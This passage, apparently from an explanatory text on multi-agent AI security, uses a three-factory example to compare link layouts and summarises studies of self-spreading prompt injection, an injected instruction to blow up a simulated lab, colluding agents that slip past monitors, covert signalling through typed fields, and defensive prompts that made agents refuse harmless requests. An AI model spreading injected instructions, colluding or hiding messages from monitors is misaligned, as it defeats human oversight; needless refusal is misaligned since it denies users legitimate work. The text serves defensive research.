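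Standing breaks leave more time for an emergency cut, and in the three linked factories the software has only three links to close. An error that starts with an ordinary member has to infect the liaison before it can leave the factory, so it can't reach another factory in the first round. It has done so by the end of the second round in 22% of cases, and by the end of the third in about half. But if the error starts with a liaison, it has already escaped in 60% of cases after one round.

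Like a fire line, the cut has to be made ahead of the spread. If the alarm comes from one factory, closing only its two links may not be enough, because the error may already have reached a second factory, which could still pass it to the third. Closing all three links is safer. Each factory also needs a plan for working alone, such as keeping to the last agreed division of production, just as a planned island in a power grid needs its own generators.

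Experiments with hostile text suggest that defenders of a larger team have only a little more time to respond. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) describes instructions that copy themselves from one agent to the next in a simulated community. Starting from one infected agent, the instructions reached all 10 agents in one group by turn 4.7 and all 20 in a larger group by turn 6.3, less than two turns later.

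The infection spread this well only when it also manipulated the scores agents use to decide which memories are important. Without that, more important memories crowded it out, and it disappeared after three turns. Preventing incoming messages from setting their own importance scores may therefore help more than cutting links a turn earlier.

### The multi-agent security tax

The cost of containment in the twelve-agent example comes from a formula. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured a related cost with real models in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*. They kept all the links but made agents more suspicious of what came over them, then tested whether the agents also became less cooperative.

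Seven agents ran a simulated chemistry laboratory, with one acting as project manager and another controlling a robot. After the team had processed two messages, the researchers sent one of the other five agents an instruction meant to make the team carry out a reaction that would blow up the laboratory. They used 12 versions of the instruction three times each, giving 36 runs for every combination of five OpenAI models and five conditions. A run counted as robust if no explosion followed.

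The five conditions were no defence and four ways of preparing every agent:

- Passive instructions told agents to beware of suspicious messages.
- Active instructions also told them to work against the spread of such messages.
- A passive "vaccine" gave them a false memory of having refused an unrelated malicious request.
- An active vaccine gave them a false memory of having refused and warned their colleagues.

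To measure cooperation, the researchers took 30 agents from earlier simulations, each with a history of seven messages, and sent them six harmless but odd requests. The cooperation score is the share of these requests that the agents carried out.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Odd but harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
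| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Passive instructions reduced successful attacks by 45% and acceptance of harmless requests by 40%. The first figure measures a team's outcome and the second a single agent's choice, but they suggest that the instructions worked rather like a partial firebreak. They made agents less receptive to anything unusual without making them much better at telling good from bad. The effect was extreme in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Under passive instructions it had no explosions in 36 runs, but its acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 26.1%.

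Defences don't always reduce cooperation. The active vaccine gave the best average protection and had no measurable effect on cooperation. This may be because an example of a refusal shows a model more precisely what to refuse than a general warning does. No defence worked for every model, though. Instructions made GPT-3.5 Turbo less robust, and GPT-4o mini had an explosion in half its runs with or without the passive vaccine.

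These results come from one scenario, with simple attacks and models that are now old. With 36 runs per condition, a single model's score can easily be off by seven percentage points. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that willingness to follow odd requests is only a proxy for how well a team works together. A laboratory whose agents refuse half of all unusual requests might still finish most of its ordinary tasks.

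### Communication and task success

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*. They changed the team's links and memory and measured completed tasks. Their results show what a team gains or loses when its members see more of one another's work. They don't show how a fault passes between agents, because the study tested a malicious user who asks the whole team to do something harmful.

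The team had four specialists. For browser tasks, for instance, one agent could navigate, another fill in forms, another scroll and another click. The table gives results for GPT-4o. In the rows with shared memory, every agent could see all of the team's past actions and reasoning.

| Layout | Browser: harmful tasks completed | Browser: ordinary tasks completed | Coding: harmful tasks completed | Coding: ordinary tasks completed |
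|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 92.9% | 9.4% | 58.0% |
| Star | 31.0% | 97.6% | 17.5% | 48.0% |
| Star with shared memory | 33.0% | 95.2% | 23.8% | 38.0% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 95.2% | 42.5% | 56.0% |
| Mesh | 7.0% | 81.0% | 20.6% | 54.0% |
| Mesh with shared memory | 8.0% | 97.6% | 15.0% | 62.0% |

The effect of more communication on ordinary work depended on how the agents were connected. Shared memory raised the mesh's success from 81.0% to 97.6% on browser tasks and from 54% to 62% on coding, but it lowered the star's success on both. A plausible reason is that agents in a mesh have no coordinator and need the history to avoid interfering with one another, while a specialist in a star already gets its instructions from the hub and has to read a lot of text it doesn't need. The samples were small (42 browser tasks and 50 coding tasks), so the star's ten-point fall in coding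 amounts to five tasks.

The results on harmful tasks show a drawback of separation that neither ρ nor algebraic connectivity measures. In the browser tests, agents in the mesh could see the whole goal, and the team refused 78% of harmful requests at the planning stage. The star refused only 45%, and its specialists received instructions such as "click this button", which look harmless by themselves. Hagag and colleagues suggest that splitting up the task hid the harm from the agents that might have refused it. A firebreak between the manufacturer's factories could have the same effect, because a procurement agent that no longer sees the other factories' orders can't notice that all three are buying the same scarce part.

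Stronger safety training reduces this problem. In the browser tests that varied the agents' roles, GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of harmful tasks in any arrangement.

No layout is safest in every case. The chain had by far the worst result on harmful coding tasks, perhaps because each agent passed on the request as an ordinary specification for the next. But in *MASTER*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that attacks succeeded least often in chains. Their attack entered through a starting agent and tried to change the behaviour of the others, so it had to get through the chain one agent at a time. A chain can apparently slow an attack that has to infect one agent after another, but it can also disguise an attack that works because later agents don't see the original request. A designer has to know which danger is greater before choosing which links to cut.

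### When separate work prevents shared error

Sometimes a team does better with fewer links even if nobody is attacking it. Suppose the forecasting agents in the three factories all predict demand for the same product, and each is right 80% of the time. If they work separately and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right in

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

of cases. If the second and third agents read the first agent's answer and always adopt it, the team is right only 80% of the time, and its unanimity makes the answer look more reliable than it is. The benefit of separate work shrinks if the agents run on the same model.

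Separation helps with questions like this because every agent has enough information to answer alone, but it hurts when the information is spread across agents. If only one logistics agent knows that a port is about to close, the other factories need to hear from it. If agents adopt true and false claims equally readily, the earlier table of rounds also applies to this warning. After two rounds, it reaches nearly eleven agents in the fully linked team but only about three in the separated one.

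A team can get some of both benefits by working separately first and comparing answers afterwards. The risk then moves to whoever combines the answers. Wang and colleagues tested attackers who controlled some of the agents and tailored those agents' answers to the method of combining them. The attacks succeeded in up to 100% of cases against existing methods, but the researchers' own similarity rule resisted all the attacks they tried.

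Separation may also help against agents that secretly work together. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor and a guardian agent that check each action. On coding tasks, these cut the success rate of a single compromised agent by 60 percentage points but gave no measurable protection against colluding agents, whose individual actions can all look acceptable. Colluding agents usually need some way to coordinate, so cutting their links is a natural thing to try. The *ORBIT* result doesn't show that cutting links would work, however, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident found a new channel when they had no approved one.

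### Partial links

A link can be partly open, so the manufacturer could keep the three links between its liaisons but restrict them in one of four ways.

| Restriction | What it keeps | What it still lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow typed messages | Routine figures, such as a forecast or stock level | Wrong values in the right format |
| Delayed links | All content, but late | Errors that nobody notices during the delay |
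| One-way links | Information flowing downstream | Any error that starts upstream |
| Links opened on demand | Help with particular problems | Anything sent while the link is open |

Typed messages consist of fixed fields, so they leave no room for persuasive wording. The software can also limit the values. If a forecast must be between 5,000 and 20,000 units in steps of 500, the figure of 105,000 can't cross. That leaves only 31 possible messages, though this is still enough for two colluding agents to exchange a letter of the alphabet with every forecast. The main loss is explanation, because a liaison can't report that a forecast depends on a promotion unless somebody has provided a field for it. This restriction therefore suits routine exchanges much better than unexpected problems.

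A delay stops an error only if someone or something notices the error before the delay ends, so an error that nobody is looking for will cross however long the delay is. Suppose people or programs in the sending factory notice an error after two hours on average and are equally likely to notice it at any moment. The share of errors still unnoticed after D hours is e^(−D/2), so a one-hour delay lets 61% of errors through and a four-hour delay lets through 14%. With a four-hour delay in each direction, a question and its answer take at least eight hours, so delays suit weekly forecasts but not rerouting a truck.

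One-way links stop errors from circulating between factories. If factory A's liaison sends to B's, and B's sends to C's, no message can return to A, and ρ falls to 3, the value for a single factory. An error that starts in A can still reach all twelve agents, while one from B can reach eight and one from C only four. If errors are equally likely to start in each factory, the average reach is eight agents instead of twelve.

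Corrections can't travel back either, so if B discovers that A's forecast is wrong, it can't tell A. Under the averaging rule, all three factories would eventually settle on A's estimate, because the others' information can't change it. The most reliable group should therefore be upstream, and a person should have a separate way to send it corrections.

A link opened on demand stays closed until an agent has a reason to use it. Treating a link that is open a tenth of the time as a link with a tenth of the strength gives a rough estimate of the effect. With all three liaison links restricted this way, ρ falls from 3.73 to 3.05, close to the value for isolated factories, and the algebraic connectivity falls from 0.46 to 0.07. The real loss of coordination should be smaller than this estimate suggests, because the links open when the factories have something to settle, not at random.

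The protection a firebreak gives depends heavily on who can open the link. An agent that has accepted a false claim may ask in good faith to send it urgently to the other factories, and a compromised agent can make the same request. The software could accept requests only for listed purposes, open the link for one exchange, and require a person's approval for anything else. At a β of 0.37, a single message from an infected liaison still has a 37% chance of carrying the error across, and three messages have a 75% chance. A link that closes after one question and one answer is therefore considerably safer than one that stays open until the agents decide they have finished.
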